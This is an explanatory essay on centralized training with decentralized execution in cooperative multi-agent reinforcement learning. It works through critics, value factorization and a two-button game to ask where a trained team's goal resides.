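# Centralized training with decentralized execution, and where a trained team's goal resides

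## The design and the question it raises

Centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) is a way to train a team of agents by reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour through trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The learning algorithm may use information about the whole team during training, but afterwards each member acts only on its own observations. Engineers use this design when members must coordinate but cannot share their observations while they work, as with many groups of robots. The trained team may reliably reach an outcome that no member can observe or evaluate, which makes it unclear what, if anything, has that outcome as its goal.

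In *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Matoses Gimenez and colleagues (2025) built a team of this kind from three small drones. The drones carry a single load on cables and have to bring it to a target position and tilt. Each drone receives the load's position and orientation, the target relative to the load, its own position, orientation and velocities, and a label for its place in the team. It receives no information about the other two drones, and the three exchange no messages, so the others' actions affect it only through the load.

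Training ran in simulation and took 17 hours on one consumer graphics card. At every step, all three drones received the same reward, a sum of six terms. A separate network, the centralized critic, took the full state of the load, the target and every drone as input and estimated how much reward the team could expect. The algorithm used those estimates to adjust the drones' behaviour. Zeng and colleagues discarded the critic before flying real drones. On a two-metre move, the team's position error was 0.52 m, compared with 0.45 m for the best centralized controller.

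Two further tests bear more directly on goals. In the first, the experimenters replaced one drone's software with a different controller and ordered that drone to pull the load out of place, then push it back too far. The other two drones compensated. A policy with access to every drone's state failed this test because it depended on that information. In the second, one drone failed in mid-air, and the remaining two kept the load under control.

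Each drone can at least observe the load and the target. The agents in one standard test problem observe less. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011; first published in 2008) describes two agents in a hallway with two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a treasure. Each agent can listen or open a door, and listening indicates the correct side 85% of the time. If either agent opens the wrong door, the tiger attacks and the team receives a penalty, but neither agent observes the attack or the penalty, and the episode continues. Agents carrying out a good pair of plans find the treasure more often than the tiger, but they never learn that they do.

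### The model of a cooperative team

Both teams fit one mathematical model, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step the world is in some state s, which may be hidden from every member. Each member chooses an action, and the combined action a moves the world to a new state with probabilities that the model specifies. Each member then receives its own observation. The team earns one shared reward, R(s, a), which depends on the state and the combined action.

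A local policy is the rule that maps one member's own history of observations and actions to its next action. It can be a large neural network or a short list. In Oliehoek and colleagues' optimal plan for a small firefighting problem, one agent goes to house 3 and the other to house 2, and an agent that finds flames goes to the same house again. The joint policy, written π, is the set of all the local policies. If the local policies involve chance, the members randomize independently, so given their histories, the probability of a combined action is the product of the members' probabilities.

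The team return is the expected sum of the shared rewards over the h steps of an episode:

J(π) = E[ r(0) + r(1) + … + r(h − 1) ]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and the expectation is over the randomness in the environment and the policies. (Many versions also discount later rewards.) J is a function of the joint policy, so a single local policy has no return until we specify what the other members do.

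The model does not require team members to receive the reward while they act. Oliehoek and colleagues assume that members never observe it, even after the episode ends, because a visible reward could reveal information about the hidden state. Planning requires only the expected return, which the planner has before the team acts.

In a learned team, the local policies are the actors, which choose actions. The centralized critic learns to estimate the team return from the whole team's information. It is used only during training, to update the actors.

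### Who has which information, and when

In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2026) sorts the field's methods into three regimes. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) distinguishes the same three regimes by the information available during training and during execution.

| Regime | Available during training | Available to a member when it acts |
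|---|---|---|
| Centralized training and execution | The whole team's observations and actions, and the shared reward | The whole team's observations |
| CTDE | The whole team's observations and actions, the shared reward, and often the hidden state | Its own history |
| Decentralized training and execution | For each learner, its own history and the shared reward | Its own history |

Full centralization turns the team into something like a single agent. It allows the best coordination, but it needs fast and reliable communication, and the number of combined actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. Fully decentralized training has the fewest requirements. Each member runs its own learning algorithm and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Because the teammates are learning too, that environment keeps changing, which complicates learning. CTDE is the only regime of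 the three that requires a separate training phase, usually in a simulator.

The last column is the same for CTDE and fully decentralized training because a finished drone takes in the same inputs either way. CTDE adds only to the information that shapes the policy during training.

The boundaries are less clear than the table makes them look. Amato calls the idea of CTDE "quite vague" and says that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it. He had already said so in Amato (2024), *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, where he chose not to offer a definition himself, and the remark remains in the September 2026 revision. He applies the term broadly, to any team whose members have information or coordination during learning that they will lack during execution. This includes a team whose members only train one shared network, with no critic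 of the whole team, and a team that first learns a central policy and then splits it into local ones.

Other papers define the term differently. *ACPO* (2026), which presents a new training method, reserves it for methods whose policies are also separate during training, and classes methods that break up a central policy as "centralized teacher with decentralized student". *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "centralized training" to mean only that all agents share one network. Amato's broader definition seems better for a question about goals, since it depends only on what information went into the policies and what information the team members still have during execution.

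### Where the design came from

The idea is much older than deep learning. Amato traces it to work on team decision theory by Marschak in 1955 and Radner in 1962, where it was natural to derive a solution for the whole team and then assign each member its part.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) brought the idea into artificial intelligence as "centralized planning for distributed agents" in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. Their example is two robots that push a box and lose time whenever they stop to communicate. They defined the Dec-POMDP and proved that solving one exactly is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. The paper appeared at a conference in 2000, although its online copy is dated 2013, and later authors usually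 cite the 2002 journal version.

The number of possible plans illustrates the difficulty. In the tiger problem, each agent has three actions and two possible observations. Over three steps, each agent has 2,187 deterministic plans, which gives about 4.8 million pairs. Over four steps, there are about 200 trillion pairs.

Oliehoek and colleagues describe a planner that has the complete model, including the reward function. It computes the plans off-line and distributes them to the agents, "who then merely execute the plans on-line". Reinforcement learning kept this division of labour, but the algorithm learns from repeated episodes, typically in a simulator, instead of being given the complete model. Amato cites a 2016 paper by Kraemer and Banerjee for this step, as does *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues,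 2020).

Deep networks made the design popular from 2017 on. Some methods, such as MADDPG and COMA, train the actors with centralized critics. Others, such as VDN and the QMIX method of Rashid and colleagues, use value factorization, which builds a team value from one local value function per member so that each member can choose actions using its own function. Rashid and colleagues also released a set of test battles in the computer game StarCraft II, in which units must defeat the enemy together, each controlled by a separate agent that sees only local observations. Amato now calls CTDE "(by far)" the most popular form of multi-agent reinforcement learning, and *SACHI* (2026), which presents another training method, describes it as the dominant framework for cooperative teams.

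### The two-button game

Drones and StarCraft units have too many moving parts for an argument about where a goal resides. A much smaller team will do. Two agents each press a button, 0 or 1, once and at the same time. Neither observes anything beforehand. The team's reward is:

| | Agent 2 presses 0 | Agent 2 presses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 presses 0** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 presses 1** | 0 | 2 |

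This is a Dec-POMDP with one state and one step. With nothing to observe, a local policy shrinks to a single number, the probability of pressing 1. Write p for agent 1's probability and q for agent 2's. The team return is then

J(p, q) = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Two agents earn 0.75 on average if they each toss a fair coin, 2 (the maximum) if they always press 1, and 1 if they always press 0. In the last case, neither agent can do better by changing its own choice, because switching to 1 produces a mismatch, which earns 0. The following sections use this same game to compare the different answers about goals.

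### What "the goal" can mean

Oliehoek and colleagues write that "the reward model defines the agents' goal or task", and also that the agents need a plan which maximizes expected long-term reward. The reward model and the plan are different things, and when people talk about behaviour in ordinary terms, they refer to a third, the goal the team appears to be pursuing.

The designer's reward function scores single moments, and it need not look much like the task. Of the six terms in the drones' reward, two concern the position and orientation of the load. One encourages the drones to point their downwash away from it, and the other three penalize abrupt changes of action, fast rotation and high thrust. Zeng and colleagues wanted the load in the right place, and they added further terms to make the flight stable, smooth and efficient.

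Training is meant to raise the team return, which measures how well a whole joint policy performs in a particular training environment. For the drones, the return depends on the range of starting positions and targets in the simulator, which the reward function does not specify. Raising the return in small steps also does not guarantee reaching its maximum. If both agents in the two-button game already press 0 nearly every time, a small increase in either one's probability of pressing 1 lowers J, so an algorithm that takes small uphill steps will settle at a return of 1. Rashid and colleagues say more generally that actor-critic methods are prone to getting stuck at inferior solutions.

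The team's goal could also be the outcome that an observer attributes to its behaviour. Someone who watched two drones hold a load steady against a hacked third would say that the team was trying to keep the load in place, and would probably not mention thrust. Goal-directedness, in a usable sense, is the degree to which the outcome a behaviour tends to bring about explains that behaviour, on a stated test. Such attributions need a test because, without one, "it always presses 0" describes the behaviour as well as "it aims at 0".

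The three differ for a two-button team that has settled on both pressing 0. The designer's payoff table ranks "both press 1" highest, but the team return is stuck at a local peak of 1. An observer who sees only the team's repeated behavior, and not the table, would most likely say that the team aims at both pressing 0. The question "What is this team's goal?" therefore has no answer until one specifies which of the three is meant.

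### Four candidate answers

After a two-button team has trained successfully, both policies are frozen (their parameters no longer change), and both agents press 1 every time. The team earns 2 in every round, and neither agent receives the other's choice or the payoff. It is natural to use the word "goal" here, and there are four candidates for what has the goal.

The goal may reside in the team's members. On this view, each agent's local policy has the goal, or a share of it, even though the policy has no access to the result. Training gave each agent a disposition that serves the outcome, and an agent can serve an outcome without checking on it.

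Another possibility is that the goal resided in the training process, which received the payoffs, compared them and increased p and q. The frozen pair would then be a product of something that had a goal, much as a timetable is a product of someone's planning. This answer depends on defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different consequences.

The goal may instead belong to the agents' joint behaviour at execution. The two button presses earn a reward of 2 together and nothing separately. If the outcome explains the agents' joint behaviour better than it explains either agent's behaviour alone, it would be right to attribute the goal to the team.

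The remaining possibility is that the goal does not reside in any one place. The designer wrote the payoff table, the training process raised the return, and the frozen pair produces the result. On this view, there is no further fact about which of them has the goal.

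## What the centralized critic does to the local policies

During training, the centralized critic is an obvious place to look for the team's goal. The critic isn't used after training, so it affects the finished team only through the changes it made to the local policies.

### One training step

Amato describes the simplest method of this kind under the name "independent actor with centralized critic". Each member i has its own actor, πᵢ, with adjustable parameters. The team shares one critic, Q̂, which takes every member's history and action as input and returns an estimate of the rewards still to come. Write τᵢ for member i's own history, τ for all the members' histories together, and a for the combined action. One step of training goes as follows:

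1. Each actor draws an action at random from its own policy, given only τᵢ, and the members act at the same time.
2. The simulator returns one shared reward, r, and a separate observation for each member. Each member's history grows by its own action and observation, which gives a new set of histories, τ′.
3. Each actor draws its next action in the same way. Together these form the next combined action, a′.
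4. The algorithm computes the temporal-difference error, δ = r + γQ̂(τ′, a′) − Q̂(τ, a), where γ is the discount factor. This is the gap between the critic's old estimate and a revised one that includes the reward just received.
5. The algorithm adjusts the critic in proportion to δ, which moves the old estimate toward the revised one.
6. For each member, the algorithm moves the actor's parameters a small distance along Q̂(τ, a) · ∇ᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ).

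The symbol ∇ᵢ stands for the slope with respect to member i's parameters. If the critic is exact, the average of the last adjustment is the gradient of the team return (up to a constant that depends on the discounting):

∇ᵢ J = E[ Q(τ, a) · ∇ᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ) ]

The second factor is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. The first factor, the value, sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative value reverses it. Only the value contains information about the other members, so the critic's information about the rest of the team reaches actor i as a single number per step.

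Most implementations subtract a baseline from that number, Q. The baseline is usually V(τ), the expected return before anyone acts. The difference, A = Q − V, is the advantage of the combined action. A baseline that does not depend on member i's action leaves the average gradient unchanged and often makes individual updates less noisy. If the critic estimates V, the temporal-difference error estimates the advantage.

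The critic is called "centralized" because of its inputs, but the word can mislead readers about what it estimates. In step 3 the next actions come from the current local policies, so the critic learns the return the team will get if its members keep behaving as they do now. Amato stresses that this is the value of the decentralized policies, not of a centralized one. In the two-button game, if each agent presses 1 with probability 0.2, the team return is 0.72, and so is an accurate critic's estimate. A planner choosing for both agents would value the game at 2.

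### What MADDPG, COMA and MAPPO change

MADDPG (Multi-Agent Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), which Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017, handles continuous actions such as a steering angle. Its actors output a single action instead of a set of probabilities. The update for member i uses the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to i's action, which is how much the estimate would change if that action shifted slightly. The critic therefore gives each actor a direction in which to adjust its action, as well as a score. MADDPG also learns from a store of past steps. Lowe and colleagues designed it for agents whose rewards may conflict, so each agent has its own centralized critic, but a cooperative team needs only one.

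The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints code for the MADDPG critic. To compute the revised estimate, the program runs a slightly older copy of each actor, for stability, and gives it only that actor's observation. It then joins the resulting actions and uses the critic to estimate their value. This computation does not include a search for a better combined action.

COMA (Counterfactual Multi-Agent policy gradients) changes the baseline. A shared reward does not reveal which member earned it, a difficulty known as credit assignment. COMA compares the combined action with what member i would have achieved on average by drawing its own action again while the others' actions stayed fixed:

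Aᵢ(τ, a) = Q(τ, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | τᵢ) · Q(τ, (b, a₋ᵢ))

Here b runs over member i's possible actions, and a₋ᵢ is the actions the others took. Suppose again that each agent in the two-button game presses 1 with probability 0.2. If both press 1, agent 1's advantage is 2 − (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0) = 1.6. If agent 1 presses 1 and agent 2 presses 0, agent 1's advantage is 0 − (0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1) = −0.8. Agent 1 therefore gets credit for pressing 1 only when agent 2 also presses 1.

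MAPPO (Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization) limits the size of each update. Let ρ be the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. MAPPO adjusts each actor to increase

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, an action that had probability 0.20 and a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.24. The critic estimates V from whole-team information, and all members use the same advantage. Independent PPO keeps the clipping but computes each member's advantage with a critic that takes only that member's history.

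According to Amato, MADDPG is no longer widely used, though its centralized critic is, and newer methods tend to outperform COMA. MAPPO is still very popular. All three methods change the size, noise or form of the signal to the actors, but the critic does not select actions for the team in any of them.

### Two buttons and an exact critic

Because the two-button game has only four outcomes, it is possible to work out exactly what a critic contributes. With p and q again the agents' probabilities of pressing 1, the slope of J = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) in p is

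∂J/∂p = 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1

Agent 1 should press 1 more often if q is above one third and less often if q is below it. The same holds for agent 2, with p in place of q.

In one example, the team starts at p = q = 0.2 with a centralized critic that has learned the payoff table exactly, including the return of 2 when both agents press 1. The slope is still 3 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so both agents learn to press 1 less often. Both probabilities keep falling while they are below one third, and the team ends up pressing 0 for a return of 1. If the agents had started at p = q = 0.5, the slope would have been +0.5, and they would have reached the best outcome with the same critic.

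The updates from individual samples show why the 2 in the table does not help. Each policy here is a sigmoid, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is commonly used to turn an unrestricted parameter θ into a probability. The slope of the log-probability of agent 1's action with respect to θ is then 1 − p = 0.8 when it presses 1 and −p = −0.2 when it presses 0. A local critic for agent 1 takes only that agent's action as input and, once trained, assigns a value of 2q = 0.4 to pressing 1 and 1 − q = 0.8 to pressing 0. The table lists the update to θ under each critic, before multiplying by the learning rate.

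| Buttons (agent 1, agent 2) | Probability | Centralized value | Resulting update | Local value | Resulting update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.04 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 1, 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 0, 1 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.16 |
| 0, 0 | 0.64 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.16 |
| **Mean update** | | | **−0.064** | | **−0.064** |
| **Variance** | | | **0.124** | | **0.037** |

With the centralized critic, the best outcome, where both agents press 1, produces a large push toward pressing 1. But this outcome occurs in only 4% of samples, while both agents press 0 in 64%, and the many small pushes toward pressing 0 outweigh the large one. The local critic has no entry for "both press 1", yet its average update is exactly the same.

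The update also increases the expected return J, as it should, but it moves the team toward the lower of J's two local maxima. With a learning rate of 1, the average update lowers both probabilities from 0.20 to 0.19, which raises J from 0.72 to about 0.728.

COMA's baseline does not help the team either. It leaves the mean at −0.064, as it must, and at this particular point even raises the variance slightly, to 0.129.

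### Why the two kinds of critic agree on average

This agreement also holds beyond small games. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proved that centralized and local critics give the local policies the same expected gradient. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) restated the result for discounted returns and extended it to critics that take the hidden state as input. For plain policy gradients without a learned critic, Amato traces the equivalence to Peshkin and colleagues (2000).

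The proof is short. A fully trained local critic estimates the average of the centralized critic's values over everything member i does not observe:

Qᵢ(τᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(τ, a) | τᵢ, aᵢ ]

The other factor in the gradient, ∇ᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ), depends only on member i's own history and action, so averaging over teammates gives the same result before or after the multiplication. The averaging happens while the critic learns if the critic is local, and as the actor accumulates updates if the critic is centralized.

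The same equation implies that the variance of the gradient is at least as large under a centralized critic as under a local one, in every parameter. The centralized critic's value varies with the teammates' actions, and that variation passes into the actor's updates. In the two-button game, the difference in variance is 0.087. About 0.082 of it comes from the samples in which agent 1 presses 1, where the centralized value is either 2 or 0 and the local value is always 0.4.

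Teammates' observations can also add noise. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game in which each of two agents receives a random binary observation and then picks a binary action. The team earns 10 if both actions match the other agent's observation, −10 if neither does, and 0 otherwise. Neither agent can do better than guess, and a local critic correctly gives every action a value of 0. A centralized critic gives a value of 10 a quarter of the time, −10 a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise. These values are accurate and have a variance of 50, but neither agent can learn anything from the variation.

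These results assume that the critics have converged to the exact values of the current policies, which both papers call unrealistic. The 2021 proofs also truncate histories to a fixed length, and the 2021 variance result requires all actors to have the same policy parameterization. The equality result applies to critics that take histories as input and does not cover critics that take only the true state.

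### Critics that take only the true state

A simulator can give the critic the hidden state in place of the members' long and noisy histories. COMA did this, and MADDPG allowed for it. Lyu and colleagues proved that this substitution can bias the gradient, so that even a perfect critic pushes the policies in the wrong direction on average.

One example is a version of the tiger problem in which opening any door ends the episode. The two agents share a reward of −2 for each round of listening, 20 for opening the treasure door together, −50 for opening the tiger's door together, and −100 for opening different doors. Suppose both agents listen twice and then open whichever door seems better. A critic that takes only the state as input gives listening a value of −18.175, whichever side the tiger is on. If both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, they will open the right-hand door next,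 for an average reward of 19.93, but the critic still values another round of listening at −18.175. It gives listening the same value for every history that leads to a given state, so its estimate doesn't change with what the agents have heard.

A critic that takes the true state as input gives agents no reason to gather information, because the state already contains what they would find out. Amato expects a team trained this way on the tiger problem to open a door immediately, without first listening for the tiger.

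Giving the critic both the histories and the state removes the bias but increases the gradient variance further. The local critic has the lowest variance, followed by the centralized history-based critic and then the critic with both histories and state. The two-button game has only one state and no observations, so none of this affects it.

### What happened in experiments

The theorems apply to critics that have finished learning. To test critics that are still learning, Lyu and colleagues trained teams on a range of standard problems, mostly with 20 runs per method. The 2021 experiments compared local critics with centralized history-based ones, and the 2024 paper added critics that take in the state.

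The Climb Game is a harsher relative of the two-button game. Two agents each choose one of three actions. The best pair of actions pays 11, but if one agent plays its part and the other picks the second action instead, the team loses 30. When both agents choose at random, the best action has an average value of about −6.3 for each of them, and the third action looks better. In 50 runs per method, teams with either kind of critic settled on the third action for both agents, which pays 5. A single controller choosing for both agents always found the 11. (By the published payoffs, agent 2 could have earned 6 by switching to its second action, so the teams did not even come to rest at a proper equilibrium.)

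In Move Box, two agents must push a heavy box together, either to a near target for 10 points or to a far one for 100. Teams with local critics and teams with centralized history-based critics both settled for the near target, while teams with a state-only critic reached the far one. Lyu and colleagues suggest that bias in the gradient can sometimes help a team escape a poor solution. The result is an exception to the pattern, but if gradient bias caused it, it is not evidence that the critic coordinates the agents.

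On most other problems the local and centralized history-based critics performed about equally. These included predator-and-prey, a small box-pushing task and the StarCraft battles. Where they differed, the local critics tended to do better:

- On the tiger problem, teams with a centralized critic learned to skip listening and open an agreed door immediately. That averages −15, since the door is equally likely to hide the treasure or the tiger.
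- In Cleaner, a maze with two paths, the best plan is for the two agents to split up. With a centralized critic, both took the longer path.
- In three navigation tasks, some runs with a centralized critic failed to reach the best solution reliably, while runs with local critics reached it.
- In Capture Target, where two agents must catch a moving target at the same moment, the centralized critic fell behind as Lyu and colleagues enlarged the grid from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12.

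Lyu and colleagues attribute these failures to the extra variance. The theory predicts something similar, but the experiments do not isolate variance as the cause. For instance, a larger grid also makes the centralized critic's learning problem harder, which could slow the team down even without gradient noise.

State-only critics did well in settings where the theory least supports using them. Combined with COMA, they gave the best results in most of the StarCraft scenarios. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, where units observe everything within a certain range and distant units rarely affect what a unit should do, so ignoring the histories loses little. This probably explains why the bias went unnoticed for years. On harder problems with more hidden information, critics that used both histories and state usually did better, and Lyu and colleagues recommend them as the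 default for an unfamiliar task.

### MAPPO against independent PPO

The most direct test of the centralized critic in current practice is to compare MAPPO with independent PPO, since the two differ mainly in the critic's inputs. Yu and colleagues made this comparison in the 2022 paper that introduced MAPPO. According to Amato's summary of the results, both methods performed very well on the standard benchmarks, and typically about equally. A version of MAPPO in which the experimenters selected the critic's inputs by hand did better than either.

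Agents in independent PPO do not always learn separately. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* lists independent PPO among the fully decentralized methods, but also describes a variant in which all agents share one actor network and one critic network. Amato counts that variant as CTDE because the shared networks learn from every agent's data. If this variant performs as well as MAPPO, the team does not need a critic that evaluates the whole team's situation, but it may still need some centralized training.

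The two methods are identical in the two-button game. Their critics estimate V, the expected return given the history, and this game has no history on which they could differ, so both converge to the same value, 0.72 at p = q = 0.2. Both methods therefore compute the same advantage, the reward minus that value. The extra variance in the earlier table arises when the critic itself scores the actions.

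More recent comparisons give a mixed picture. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a new method and reports both older ones as baselines. On three small tasks in which agents move around a plane, the average returns after 8 million steps were as follows (closer to zero is better, with standard deviations in parentheses):

| Task | MAPPO | Independent PPO | COMA |
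|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | −67.96 (4.22) | −67.01 (2.40) | −109.09 (3.61) |
| Speaker Listener | −9.10 (0.53) | −9.41 (0.58) | −31.80 (2.94) |
| Reference | −12.19 (0.43) | −29.63 (1.16) | −39.71 (1.76) |

On the first two tasks, MAPPO and independent PPO are within a standard deviation of each other, but on Reference the gap is far too large to be noise. The equality theorem allows such a gap because it assumes critics that have finished learning, and a critic with only local inputs may still be far from its final values after 8 million steps. These results alone cannot confirm that explanation. COMA, which assigns credit in a more elaborate way, came last on all three tasks.

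Results in two papers from 2026 also support giving the critic more information. In one of them, *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* trained agents to play a board game about resilience, and MAPPO learned faster and reached higher long-term returns than independent learners. This is one application, and the game mixes cooperation with competition, so a theorem about teams with a single shared reward does not strictly cover it.

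McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, studied teams in which some members are learning and the rest are strangers whose behaviour the algorithm does not control. They compared critics that receive only the learners' histories with critics that also receive the strangers' histories. Critics with the additional histories matched or outperformed the others in how quickly the learners improved and in their final returns. Both kinds of critic were centralized, so the comparison does not settle whether local critics would have sufficed.

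A drawback of a centralized critic is that its input grows with each agent added to the team. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a study of carbon prices and the power sector, describes how each agent's critic under independent PPO stays the same size however many agents there are. The study also includes the caveat that independent PPO has no guarantee against credit assignment problems.

*Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (2025) raises a different objection to centralized critics. One agent's bad behaviour affects the values the critic gives the others, which impairs their learning. Several methods therefore split the critic into one part per agent, a form of value factorization. The objection is fair, but on average it applies equally to local critics. In the two-button game, if agent 2 rarely presses 1, the value of agent 1 pressing 1 falls under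 both critics, though the centralized critic also adds noise.

### What a view of the whole team is good for

If exact critics of both kinds push the policies in the same direction on average, the argument for the centralized critic has to be that its values are easier to learn, which is reasonable. In the two-button game, each pair of buttons always gives the same reward, so a centralized critic can learn the four rewards from a few samples of each and never has to revise them. A local critic has to estimate 2q, which falls from 0.4 to 0.2 when q falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Each time agent 2's policy changes, agent 1 learns from outdated values until its critic adjusts.

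In longer games the centralized critic also goes out of date, since its estimates depend on how the team will act later, but it still has less to average over than a decentralized critic. Lyu and colleagues accept this argument in both papers and describe a tradeoff in which a centralized critic probably has smaller errors in its values but makes updates noisier. Which effect is larger depends on the task, the number of agents and how well the networks represent long histories. A critic that receives both the histories and the state has the noisiest gradient in theory but often performs best in practice, apparently because it is easier to learn, though Amato says the exact reason is still unclear.

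So the centralized critic can be very useful to the engineer. It is less useful as a home for the team's goal. It evaluates what the members are doing, and it does not work out what they should do instead. At p = q = 0.2 an exact critic contains the information that pressing 1 together pays 2, and a planner with that information would simply have both agents press 1. The actors receive only a score for the actions they happened to sample, and they drift toward pressing 0. (There is a proof that an actor and its critic can be modelled as one agent, but such an agent would not have to be a planner for the team.)

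The expected direction of learning does not require a component that takes in the whole team. If the engineer replaces the centralized critic with two accurate local ones, the average update stays the same at every value of p and q. Individual runs may still differ, especially near the dividing line at one third, where a few noisy updates can decide which peak the team reaches. The engineer cannot remove the shared reward, because without it neither kind of critic would have anything to estimate.

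## What each team member keeps after training

At the end of training, the engineer removes the critic, the environment's hidden state, the teammates' observations and actions, and the shared reward. If the members have the team's goal, it must be in what remains. Each member keeps its network's frozen parameters and a memory of its own history. In most deep methods, this memory is the internal state of a recurrent network, which starts empty in each episode and updates with every observation. A member can therefore respond differently to the same observation depending on what came before, even though its parameters are frozen.

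| Method | What the engineer can discard | What each member keeps |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO and other actor-critic methods | The critic and everything it took as input | An actor and its memory |
| VDN | The sum that joined the local values | A local value network and its memory |
| QMIX | The mixing network and the networks that set its weights | A local value network and its memory |

An actor has no estimate of how well the team is doing. In the two-button game it consists only of the number p, which is close to 1 after successful training. p would be just as close to 1 if the designer had given the team a reward of 5 when both actors pressed 1, or a separate reward of 1 for each actor that pressed 1. Inspecting the actor would therefore show what it does but not which reward it was trained on.

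### Value factorization

Members trained by value factorization keep more. In the method known as VDN, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, gave each member a network that assigns a value Qᵢ(τᵢ, aᵢ) to each of its actions, given its own history. During training the algorithm adds up the members' values:

Q_tot(τ, a) = Q₁(τ₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(τₙ, aₙ)

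It compares this sum with a target, which is the shared reward plus the discounted sum of every member's highest value at the next step, and adjusts all the networks to reduce the squared difference. Only the sum has to match the target. No member has its own reward, and the method does not require any single Qᵢ to be an expected return. For this reason, Amato notes, as do Rashid and colleagues, that Qᵢ is strictly speaking a utility and not a value function.

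A sum is largest when each of its terms is largest. If every member picks the action with its own highest value, the team therefore picks the combined action with the highest Q_tot, and nobody has to search through all the combinations. Son and colleagues stated this condition in general form in 2019 and named it the Individual-Global-Max principle, or IGM:

argmax Q_tot(τ, a) = (argmax Q₁(τ₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(τₙ, aₙ))

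The IGM condition relates the members' choices to the *learned* team value, Q_tot. If Q_tot is inaccurate, the members can satisfy IGM and still choose badly.

QMIX keeps the condition but relaxes the sum. Its mixing network may combine the local values in any way, provided that raising one member's value never lowers the total:

∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every member i

Rashid and colleagues enforce this by keeping the mixing network's weights at zero or above. Other networks compute those weights from the hidden state, so the state can influence the total in any way.

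In a two-step game from the same paper, agent 1 first chooses which of two payoff tables the agents will face. One table pays 7 whatever they do. The other pays 8 if both choose action B, 1 if only one of them does, and 0 if neither does. Rashid and colleagues trained a VDN team and a QMIX team on entirely random play. The VDN team valued the best outcome of the riskier table at 6.51, so it chose the table that pays 7. The QMIX team correctly valued that outcome at 8 and chose the riskier table. The teams had the same reward and the same kind of experience, but agent 1 learned a different first move because the engineer had combined the agents' local values differently.

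### An additive fit to the two-button game

What number does a VDN member end up with? In *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) derived an exact answer for the best additive fit to a set of data. When there is only one state to consider, it is

Qᵢ(aᵢ) = E[ y | aᵢ ] − ((n − 1)/n) · E[ y ] + wᵢ

Here y is the target and n is the number of members. The first term is the average target when member i takes action aᵢ, taken over its teammates' actions in the data. The second is a baseline that does not depend on the action. The wᵢ are arbitrary constants that sum to zero across the team, so only the differences between a member's action values are meaningful. The result requires that the members acted independently while collecting the data and that every combination of actions occurred.

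In the two-button game, the target is just the reward. The table shows the fit (with wᵢ = 0) to data from agents that toss fair coins and to data from agents that each press 1 with probability 0.2.

| | Data from p = q = 0.5 | Data from p = q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward when a member presses 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Average reward when a member presses 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Baseline (half the overall average) | 0.375 | 0.36 |
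| Local value of pressing 1 | 0.625 | 0.04 |
| Local value of pressing 0 | 0.125 | 0.44 |
| Fitted team value of both pressing 1 (true value 2) | 1.25 | 0.08 |
| Fitted team value of a mismatch (true value 0) | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Fitted team value of both pressing 0 (true value 1) | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| **Resulting choice** | **Both press 1** | **Both press 0** |

The two columns have the same payoffs and differ only in the teammate's past behaviour, which reverses the choice. The difference between a member's two local values is 3q − 1, the same slope that the actors followed under a critic, so the choice again switches at q = 1/3.

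The wrong choice can also sustain itself. Suppose the members on the right of the table act on their values and press 0, except that one time in ten they press a random button. Each then presses 1 in 5% of rounds, so the next fit uses average rewards of 0.1 for pressing 1 and 0.95 for pressing 0, and the members keep preferring 0. Members that started out pressing 1 would be just as stable, with averages of 1.9 for pressing 1 and 0.05 for pressing 0. Wang and colleagues proved that when a team learns from its own recent play with little enough randomness, at least one stable set of values yields the best policy. The two-button game has such a set, but it also has a stable set that yields a worse policy.

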